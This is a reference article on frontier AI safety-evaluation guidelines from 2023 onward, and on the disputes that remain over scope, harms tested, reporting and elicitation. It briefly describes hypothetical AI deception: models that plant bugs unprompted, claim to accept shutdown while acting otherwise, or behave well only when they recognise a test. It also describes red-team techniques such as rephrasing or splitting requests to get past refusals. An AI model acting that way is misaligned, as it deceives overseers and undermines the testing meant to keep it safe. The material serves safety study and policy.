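# Safety assessment guidelines for frontier AI models: the practices proposed in 2023 and the disputes that remain

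## What a pre-release safety assessment is and why guidelines appeared in 2023

In a pre-release safety assessment, a developer tests a newly trained AI model and decides whether it is safe enough to offer to users, and with what protections. Guidelines for these assessments mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies, industry bodies and governments published the first shared guidelines in 2023. Before that, each developer largely chose for itself what to test and what to tell the public.

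There is no single agreed definition of a frontier model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines it as one that is close to, or exceeds, the average capability of the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper includes the second condition because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, at first used a stricter definition. Reuters (2023) reported that it focused on models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, which, taken literally, excludes every model already on the market. The Forum's current definition, in *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.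 Under any of these definitions, a model can stop counting as frontier when rivals overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

### Between training and release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising others. Developers usually alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, so they rarely test only once, at the end. They then build the model into a product, with a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. They may release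 the model through that product or publish its parameters for anyone to download.

GPT-4 shows how long this can take. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testing report published with the model, training ended in August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for harmful behaviour. The card distinguishes "GPT-4-early", which followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, from "GPT-4-launch", which had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, having tested similar versions before, and released the model four days later (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). A test of the early version shows what the model can do with few restraints, while a test of the launch version comes closer to showing what the public will encounter.

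The boundary between "before" and "after" release is not always clear. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and Shevlane and colleagues thought that even this could call for a prior assessment, especially where the model writes code for AI researchers. Agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make the boundary even less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the usual stages of development, testing and operation, but warns that testing before deployment is a poor guide to how agents behave in use.

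### Four questions about one cyberattack

Suppose a user asks a new model to help break into a hospital's computer network. An assessor can ask four questions about that request, and answering one does not answer the others.

To test whether a model can break into a computer system, testers give it parts of the job, such as finding a flaw in some code or writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. OpenAI contracted cybersecurity experts to try this with GPT-4. The model could explain some flaws if the code was short enough for it to take in at once, but it did badly at building exploits. It wrote convincing phishing messages when given background on the target. Capability tests like these don't show what the model will do when nobody is steering it towards the task.

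That is a question of the model's disposition, or whether it would do harm. Shevlane and colleagues call tests of this kind alignment evaluations. In the hospital's case, the worry might be a model that works as an ordinary coding assistant but, without any user asking, inserts subtle bugs into the hospital's software for later use. Asking the model does not help much, because it may state that it has no objection to being shut down and still behave differently when it gets a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Testers therefore have to watch the model in many settings, including some designed to seem like opportunities to misbehave.

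Testers of safeguards assume that somebody wants harmful help and will work to get it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse such malicious requests and monitored its use. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get round these measures, for example by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that each look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both methods still sometimes work. Shevlane and colleagues count a model's resistance to malicious users as part of its alignment, but there is good reason to treat safeguards separately, because filters and account checks sit outside the model and can fail even if the model is well aligned.

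Finally, a risk assessment must estimate what harm would follow, which requires facts that no test of the model can supply, such as who would attack a hospital, what tools they already have, and how good its defences are. OpenAI made a rough start on this when it compared GPT-4 with existing hacking tools. It judged the model no improvement for exploiting flaws or moving through a network, but thought it could make some steps of an attack cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups were already using such systems, but the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

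Capability tests are nevertheless the dominant method, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They are probably also the easiest of the four to score, because a tester can set a task and see whether the model completes it.

### The argument for testing dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from inside the companies it would constrain. They started from the premise that general-purpose training produces abilities nobody aimed for. Developers cannot infer these abilities from a model's design, so they have to look for them. Many rules under discussion at the time, including the EU's draft AI Act, classified risks by how people use a system. Shevlane and colleagues responded that a sufficiently dangerous model is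 a risk even when its use looks harmless. For example, a model used as a homework tutor might also be able to write attack code.

They considered only extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption of the political order on a similar scale. They listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep copies of itself running. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Because of that assumption, a developer cannot answer a worrying capability result by pointing out that most users are honest. It has to show very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that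 the model will behave as intended.

The developer would then base its next steps on the test results. Before a large training run, it would test smaller models and try to forecast the larger one's capabilities. It would test again at intervals during the run, and if the results were bad enough, it would delay or pause, change the method or settle for a weaker model. The results would also help it decide whether to release the model and on what terms. Shevlane and colleagues favoured a gradual release, with testing and monitoring afterwards and the option to withdraw the model at any time. They also wanted developers of such models to strengthen security against insiders, foreign states and the model itself, and to report results to outsiders.

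The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. Nobody can list every route to disaster in advance. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it perform much better, and a pre-release test could easily have missed that. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. This worry was speculative in 2023, but by early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Developers can also spoil a test by training models to pass it, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It concludes that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

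The paper also sets no threshold for the "sufficiently concerning" results that should stop a training run, so two developers could accept its whole argument, obtain the same result and make opposite decisions.

### Why companies wanted common guidelines

Few specialists disputed that developers should test their models. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment and test for dangerous capabilities. The researchers chose which 92 people to invite, so the figure reflects the views of people already close to the subject. Respondents from the companies were, on average, more favourable than the academics. Yet there was no common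 way of testing, and Schuett and colleagues observed that best practices "have not yet emerged".

One result was that outsiders could not readily compare the safety of different models. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, examined the two usual kinds of disclosure, short "model cards" and long technical reports, and found no standard list of risks in either. They defined nine risk categories and used public information to profile five AI systems, marking each risk yes or no. They acknowledged that this gave remote and immediate risks the same weight. Developers also withheld details of design and training, citing competition or possible misuse.

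Even the terminology was imprecise. OpenAI used "red teaming" informally for several kinds of testing and acknowledged that the term caused confusion. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies presented a common definition in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* as a starting point for discussion with governments and researchers.

Competition gave companies another reason to support guidelines, since a developer that tests for longer may lose ground to one that does not. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cited the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launch. It also asked forecasters how the way it released the model might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without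 that further delay.

A common rule could ease the pressure, because a developer would not fall behind its rivals by testing if they had to test for just as long. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period. But that would require companies to trust or check one another, and the survey's respondents were much less enthusiastic about this than about assessing risks before deployment. On a scale from −2 to 2, assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9, letting rival labs scrutinise one another 0.7, and notifying other labs 0.4.

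Governments were also asking for assurance. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. The Associated Press (2023) described the commitments as meant to ensure that products are safe before release. A company that makes such a promise needs some agreement on what keeping it involves.

### The documents of 2023 in order

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4 with its system card.
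- May: Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Schuett and colleagues published their survey.
- 21 July: the White House announced the *Voluntary Commitments* of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum.
- September: Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.
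- 24 October: the Partnership on AI published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.
- 25 October: the Forum named its first director and issued its first paper on red teaming.
- 27 October: the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*.
- 30 October: the G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) published with their statement. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day.
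- 1–2 November: governments and companies met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which produced the *Bletchley Declaration*.

### Who issues guidelines

Of the documents on this list, only the executive order placed legal duties on developers, and only through some of its provisions. Each document's weight depends a good deal on who issued it.

An industry body represents its member companies. Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum, and their representatives make up its operating board. It has the American tax status of a business association, although it says it does not lobby. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. An industry body can draw on test results and methods that outsiders never see, but it has no legal power over members that ignore its advice. The Partnership on AI, founded in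 2016, is a mixed case because its members include universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

Standards organisations work more slowly and for a wider public. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical specifications that any firm can adopt. These are voluntary unless a contract or law relies on them, as EU law often does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also writes voluntary frameworks, although it is a government agency. EPIC (2023) pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out six months before the White House commitments. ANSI (2023) reported in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* that the companies' promises in July included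 working with standards-setting bodies.

Unlike either of them, a regulator has statutory powers over firms that never agreed to its rules. Depending on the statute, it can demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Shevlane and colleagues imagined that a regulator or an outside auditor might one day have to approve a risky training run.

Schuett and colleagues offered a simple model of how these bodies interact. Companies try out different practices, the best become common, standards organisations write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. They added that the steps often happen in parallel. In 2023, for example, European legislators were arguing over rules for general-purpose models while the companies were still working out their first tests.

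## What the 2023 documents asked developers to do

Five texts contain most of what companies and governments expected of developers in 2023: the White House commitments, the Frontier Model Forum's paper on red teaming, the Partnership on AI's guidance, a British government list of safety processes and the G7 code of conduct. They appeared within just over three months, and the later ones drew a good deal on the White House commitments.

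That first text was the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight commitments that seven companies accepted in July. Eight more companies joined in September, listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They accepted a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which differs mainly in its clause on which models are covered. The companies intended both versions to apply until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

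One of the eight commitments was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the July companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum. Its four aims were to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change (Anthropic, 2023). Only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to safety could join, though the founders did not explain how they would judge that commitment. They promised a public library of tests for frontier models in the first year.

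Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, doubted the Forum's safety aims and described it as perhaps the first true AI lobby, although the Forum says it does not lobby. In October the members announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). They also published *What is Red Teaming?* (Frontier Model Forum, 2023).

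The Partnership on AI consulted more widely, working from April 2023 with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, research institutes and policy groups (Partnership on AI, 2023). The result was *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which it opened to public comment until January 2024.

The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. It wrote *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) to help readers understand and compare those policies, and called the document a "potential menu" from which companies could choose. The last of the five documents, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions for developers to take while governments work out more lasting rules.

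| | White House | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | UK government | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | US administration, with the companies' agreement | Four AI companies | Non-profit with company, academic and civil society members | British government | G7 governments |
| Models covered | July: above the industry frontier. September: above the company's own best | Frontier models and products built on them | All foundation models, in three tiers | Models that match or exceed today's best | "Most advanced" systems, with no definition |
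| Harms to test for | Weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, societal risks | Harmful capabilities and outputs, threats to infrastructure | Malicious use and a wide range of social harms | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, societal harms, weak security | White House list plus disinformation, human rights and chain reactions |
| When | Major public releases | Repeatedly, at no set time | From before development until retirement | Before, during and after training, and after release | Several checkpoints, above all before release |
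| Outside testers | Independent experts contribute | Used in some examples | Yes, for most releases | Yes, especially before release | Yes |
| What to report | Public report on each significant release | Nothing specified | Public report, including "key ingredients" | Full details to government, summaries to the public | Public report on each significant release |
| After a bad result | Nothing specified | Add safeguards and test again | Reduce the risk and adapt the release | Apply safeguards agreed in advance, or pause | Reduce the risk; do not deploy if risks are "not acceptable" |

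### Which models the documents covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to "generative models that are overall more ...". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the companies did not commit to testing the products they were already selling. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read the clause as covering only the next generation of models.

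The clause also leaves out some new models. A company that trailed the leader could release its best model yet without having to test it, as long as a rival already had a better one. A model could also be unusually dangerous in one field, such as biology, without being more powerful "overall". And it is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed and nearly every later flagship model exceeds it. If it means the day of release, the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a better model, and the clause covers only models that surpass every earlier one.

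In September the White House changed the comparison, so that the commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that made them. It probably did this because new signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to train a model stronger than everything else on the market, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The new wording covered each company's next flagship, even if its rivals already had stronger models.

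It still left out smaller and cheaper versions, and updates that did not make a model more powerful overall. Read literally, it also left out any model weaker than one the company had built but not released, because it compared new models with the best model the company had "produced". Neither scope clause limited the more general promises, such as sharing information with governments or researching bias.

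The definitions treated GPT-4 differently. In the autumn of 2023 it fell outside the July commitments, which mentioned it by name, and outside the Forum's founding definition, which required a model to exceed the best existing ones. The British definition included it because models that matched the best also counted as frontier AI. The Partnership on AI gave it as an example of its middle tier, "advanced narrow and general purpose", and reserved the top tier for models that went well beyond the state of the art. The G7 did not define "advanced AI systems", so each organisation had to decide whether the code applied.

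### The harms they listed

The White House named five areas for red teams to examine. Three are dangerous capabilities: helping with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and self-copying. The fourth is what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical systems. The fifth is societal risk, such as bias and discrimination.

The G7 code uses almost the same headings, in places word for word. Both texts ask developers to consider how a system could help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", and add that such abilities can also serve defenders. The G7 governments added nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and human rights, and events that could set off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity.

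The British list separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, a distinction the White House text does not make. Under "controllability," it asks developers to test whether a model applies its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. Societal harms and system security have their own headings.

The Partnership covers the widest range of risks, including bioweapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, non-consensual imagery, over-reliance on AI, environmental damage and the treatment of the workers who label training data. It divides these into "known" risks, for which there is reasonable evidence, and "speculative" ones that nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly.

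These lists classify misinformation in different ways. The White House left it out of its red-teaming topics and addressed fake images and audio through a separate promise to develop watermarks or other labels. The G7 said developers should test for disinformation as a threat to democracy. The British government counted deception and manipulation as dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A developer could therefore treat the same persuasive chatbot as a labelling problem, a social harm or a security threat, depending on which document it followed.

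### When to test, and what counted as red teaming

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet for the public, promised internal and external testing of the companies' AI systems "before their release". The commitments themselves promise less, because they require red teaming only for "all major public releases of new models within scope". This exempts models excluded by the scope clause and models that a company uses only internally. The timing appears in the introduction, which describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but no commitment sets a deadline for finishing the tests.

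The British government gave a fuller timetable. Before training a model, the developer would test the model's predecessors to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. It would test the new model at checkpoints fixed in advance, test it extensively after training, and repeat the tests at regular intervals after release. Outside evaluators would take part throughout, with enough time and with access to versions that lacked safety measures. The G7 code also calls for several checkpoints and independent external testing, but leaves the details to developers.

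All five documents relied on red teaming, and the Forum's paper was the companies' attempt to explain it. They defined it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" in search of harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Most of the paper then describes what each founding company had done:

- Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists explore GPT-4 without any added safety measures. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it, in weekly rounds.
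- OpenAI drew its outside testers of GPT-4 from fields ranging from chemistry to law. The paper counts 41 of them, fewer than the system card does.
- Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot version of its model Gopher, while a third program scored the answers. This produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. It first worked out with them which threats mattered and what stood in an attacker's way. It then taught them to get round the model's refusals and let them work without the monitoring it applies to the public.

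These exercises were all called red teaming but had little else in common. A count of offensive replies cannot be compared with a biologist's judgement of how far a model would help an attacker, and neither shows whether Bing Chat was ready for release. In its part of the paper, Anthropic conceded that red teaming was "more art than science" and argued for a repeatable process that would allow comparison between models. The Forum did not provide one. *What is Red Teaming?* sets no minimum number of testers, lists no required subjects and contains no commitment from any member to improve its future exercises.

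Governments also had difficulty defining red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticised the "strikingly vague" description of the technique in President Biden's executive order, which relied on it, and cited the Forum's admission that the term lacked a clear definition.

### What to publish and what to do about a bad result

Four of the five documents asked for public reports. Under the White House commitments, a report had to cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The G7 asked for reports covering much the same topics, plus risks to human rights.

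The British document divides the information by audience. Governments would get the complete version, starting before training with the planned computing power and the reasons the training run was safe enough to carry out. Rival companies would get general lessons, and the public would get summaries that left out commercially sensitive details and instructions for eliciting dangerous abilities. Governments would learn far more this way than from a system card, but the British government admitted that suitable authorities to receive the information might not exist yet.

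It also went furthest on what should follow a bad result. A developer would decide in advance which results were too risky and commit to particular safeguards for each level of risk. It would also prepare to pause development or withdraw access if a model reached a level before those safeguards were in place. The developer would define each threshold precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It might also set an earlier warning level, so that a fast-improving model did not overshoot the threshold. Once the safeguards were in place, the developer would assess the remaining risk and inform the government before release. Companies began to publish similar safety frameworks in September 2023.

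The other documents say much less about when to stop a release. The White House commitments required companies to test whether their models could help build a weapon and, within limits, to report it if they could, but none of the eight commitments stopped a company from releasing such a model. The G7 did say that organisations should not deploy systems posing substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it gave no way to tell when a risk was substantial. The British text had the clearest rule for stopping a release, but it stressed that it was not telling anyone to adopt that rule.

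### One frontier model under the Partnership's guidance

The Partnership's guidance is the only one of the five that changes with both the type of model and the way a developer releases it. On its website, a developer chooses one of three model types and one of four release types and receives a matching list of up to 22 guidelines. Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices that go further.

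The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) applies all 22 of its guidelines to a frontier model offered through an API, a connection that lets other programs send requests to the model while its parameters stay on the company's servers. A general-purpose model would point to the frontier tier if it clearly outperformed everything available or could operate a computer for its user. The Partnership tells developers to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

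Before there is a model to test, the developer forecasts its capabilities and writes a "pre-systems card" describing the planned training data, tests and safety measures. As a recommended extra, it writes a safety case, an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop. It builds and tests smaller versions first, then updates its forecasts. It also sets up a process for deciding when not to release a model.

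The 2023 documents asked developers to have teams from several disciplines test the finished model for unfairness, harmful outputs and new risks before release. Developers were also asked to give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to run their own evaluations, and to have independent experts and affected users try to make the model misbehave. They would then publish their methods, results and known gaps, along with "key ingredients" such as the model's size and the computing power used to build it. They would also verify who their customers are, limit how fast customers can send requests, and filter content.

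Once customers have access, the developer must monitor use, tell regulators about critical incidents, and follow written criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model. The remaining guidelines concern society at large. For example, the developer must pay data workers above the local living wage, assess effects on human rights, and disclose severe risks to the labour market.

If the red team reports that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack, the baseline practice is to address the risk and "adapt deployment plans accordingly". That might mean a delay, a better filter or a smaller group of customers. The guidance does not specify which of these to choose or how much help would be too much.

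If the developer keeps the same model in "closed development", only eight guidelines apply. The Partnership on AI still expects internal evaluation and outside red teaming, but drops the separate guideline on external evaluation, the pre-systems card and the public report. This makes sense for a model that only staff and a few testers can reach, though it does little about the risks of internal use. It makes less sense when a company builds the model directly into its products without releasing it separately, which the checklists also count as closed development. Customers would then depend on a frontier model, but the checklist includes neither monitoring nor incident reports.

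The Partnership advises developers of frontier models to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider publishing the parameters only after they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. It provides no checklist for developers who ignore this advice and publish anyway. The Partnership says its guidance grows stricter as models become more capable and more available, but it gives only two short paragraphs of advice on the most capable models in their most available form.

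### What the 2024 expansion changed

Comments on the first version persuaded the Partnership that it had given too much responsibility to the companies that train models. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub, the code-sharing company, on models with openly available parameters. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) reported the results that July. It listed 15 measures and divided responsibility for them among four groups: the companies that train models, those that adapt them, the services that host them and the developers who build applications with them.

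Srikumar and colleagues divided safety work among several parties. To help prevent sexual images made without a person's consent, for example, the company that trains an image model can remove harmful material from its training data. Whoever adapts the model can add filters, a hosting service can take down versions designed to produce such images, and an application developer can give users a way to report them. After an open release, the original company cannot do all of this itself, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Srikumar and colleagues also warned that safety work can be neglected when so many parties share responsibility for it.

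In November 2024 the Partnership on AI published three checklists, for frontier models with restricted access, frontier models in closed development, and open models in the tier below the frontier. In the open-model checklist, the Partnership suggests holding open models to a higher standard than proprietary ones when testing for abuse, because fewer remedies are available after release. Testers might, for instance, deliberately train a model to behave as badly as possible and see how bad its behavior gets. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* recommended the Partnership's approach to the EU officials who were then drafting a code of practice.

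Little changed for the frontier model in the example above. The restricted-access checklist has the same 22 headings as in 2023, and there is still no separate checklist for an open frontier model. The expansion mainly extended the guidance to more parties and did not change the tests for the most capable models.

### Shared promises and missing numbers

The four broader documents all asked developers to test their models internally, let outsiders test them, and publish something about the results. They agree largely because they share text and corporate backers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it would be if they had been written independently. The British government took six of its nine processes from the July commitments, and the G7 borrowed the White House's wording. Several companies that signed the commitments also helped to write the Partnership's guidance.

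None of the documents sets a test score or estimated level of risk above which a model must stay off the market, and even the British government left companies to set their own thresholds. This was reasonable, because a threshold fixed in 2023 might have been badly wrong. Many properties of models had no accepted method of evaluation, and nobody knew how well existing tests predicted harm.

The lack of any minimum effort is harder to excuse, because setting a minimum testing period does not require a mature science of evaluation. The Partnership asked for "sufficient" access and time for outside evaluators, and the British government asked for sufficient time too. Neither gave a number of days or testers, and the White House set no minimum either. A company that spent an afternoon on red teaming could therefore describe its work in the same words as one that spent six months.

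The documents set no penalties for companies that broke their commitments. The G7 governments said they would develop tools for monitoring whether organisations followed the code, and the White House called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Until such obligations existed, a company that fell short risked mainly bad publicity, and outsiders would often have to rely on the company's own reports to learn that it had.

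### The dispute over which harms to test

The 2023 documents listed weapons and discrimination side by side, but there was still disagreement about how much attention each deserved. Some researchers and officials wanted assessments to focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while others wanted equal attention given to discrimination, misinformation and other harms that people already suffer.

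Those who put catastrophe first can argue that some harms cannot be corrected after release. If a chatbot turns out to insult one group of users, its developer can correct it after complaints, although some people will already have been hurt. No update can undo a successful biological attack, so developers have to test for that danger before release. This is why Shevlane and colleagues built their proposal around extreme harm. The British government also argued that capabilities are the main driver of risk, so the heaviest measures should fall on the few developers with the most capable models.

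The developer is also unusually well placed to do this work. Anthropic's biosecurity testers needed a secure interface with the normal monitoring switched off, which no outsider could have arranged. They found that the company's models could sometimes give accurate, expert-level knowledge, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that serious risks might arrive within two or three years. However, discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and those organizations can test for it in ways the original developer cannot.

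Advocates of equal treatment argue that present harms have victims and records, so researchers can check whether a test detects them. Researchers cannot check a test for catastrophe this way until it is too late. Advocates also argue that rules covering only the next and most powerful model do not help people whom an existing model treats unfairly. The White House wrote of the "insidiousness and prevalence" of bias, discrimination and threats to privacy in AI's track record. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the Partnership's guidance in 2023 but said that regulation of the documented harms of automated systems urgently needed updating.

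Another objection is that red teaming can miss harms from systems that work as intended. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) described red teaming as a practice from security engineering that looks for ways in which a system does not work as intended. A hiring tool can work as intended and still reject more qualified women than qualified men. No single decision would look like a fault, and the pattern would appear only across thousands of applications. Finding it takes statistics and knowledge of the people affected, which a red team does not gain by adding "bias" to its list of topics.

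Those who want developers to test for discrimination reply that leaving it to employers and banks is not enough, because a bias in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it and only the developer knows what went into the training data. Those more concerned about catastrophic misuse reply that the lack of recorded AI-assisted mass attacks is poor evidence that the risk is small, because the abilities in question are new.

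The two kinds of testing compete for money and, above all, for influence over the release. They need not compete for the same people, since a virologist is of little use in an audit of hiring decisions. In decisions about release, the documents implicitly gave less weight to testing for bias. The British government's example of a threshold that could hold back a model was an increased risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The White House wanted companies to discuss bias in their reports and prioritise research on it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies' own safety frameworks set out how they will evaluate models for severe risks.

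Giving catastrophic risks more weight in decisions to stop a release is defensible, because nobody can correct those mistakes afterwards. That does not justify letting a developer release a model regardless of its results on discrimination tests. A pass mark would have been easiest to write in 2023 for known harms such as discrimination, but none of the five documents proposed one.

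## How a dangerous-capability test is run and where it can fail

The 2023 documents told developers to test for dangerous capabilities but gave them little guidance on how to do it. Four later publications fill in much of the procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) sorts tests into types, and a companion, *Issue Brief: Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024), collects advice from safety experts at the member companies. The Forum's much longer *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains how developers use test results to judge risk. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. All four publications are advisory.

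In the hospital example from the start of this reference, a developer wants to know whether its new model would let a person with little training break into a hospital's network. Most large developers now have to answer some version of this question, since every member of the Frontier Model Forum names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its safety framework (Frontier Model Forum, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

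### From a threat to a set of tasks

The assessors begin by describing the attack in detail, usually with help from experts in the field. The attacker has to find a way into the network, take over more machines, avoid notice, and then steal or lock the records. A beginner can do some of these steps with free tools but will get stuck on the others. The Forum's 2025 report calls these harder steps "bottlenecks" and describes tests built around them. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little to what the attacker could already do.

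The Forum's brief on best practices also advises testers to consider marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what a search engine already offers. It makes an exception for harms such as bias, where the presence of any bias can matter more than how the system compares with the alternatives.

Next the assessors need tasks that represent the hard steps. In cyber testing these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to obtain a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. They are popular in large part because a computer can check the answer, but testers who automate their marking tend to end up testing only what a computer can mark. In the hospital case, a program can confirm that the model found the flag, but it cannot easily determine whether the hospital's staff would have noticed the intruder on the first day. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators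 to write down in advance what a test should measure and what it leaves out, and to read the individual questions where they can.

The experts may also pick the wrong bottleneck. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails to think up new biological threats but helps an attacker in another way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at planning and the other at carrying plans out.

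### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model that refuses every request will score zero on a hacking test, even if it can hack well. Assessors therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a practice called elicitation. They may test a version with most of its refusals removed, reword the instructions, supply hacking tools, allow more computing time for reasoning, or train the model further on the skill being tested. The Forum's taxonomy calls these "maximal capability" tests and separates them from tests of the product with its safeguards on. This is an improvement on the Forum's 2023 paper, which called both kinds of test red teaming.

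How hard the assessors should try depends on the attacker they have in mind. Someone misusing the model through its normal interface can reword a request many times, while someone who has stolen the parameters can also retrain the model if they have the data and computing power. The Forum advises against assuming an attacker with unlimited resources, which keeps the test realistic but also gives the developer some room to assume a weak one.

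Small changes in wording can considerably affect how a model responds. The Forum's best-practice brief notes that a model may respond differently to a question about explosive devices than to one about homemade fireworks, and recommends phrasing each task in several ways.

If testers adjust their prompts by trial and error until the model does well on a set of questions, part of the final score comes from the adjusting. NAAIMES calls the failure to guard against this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test.

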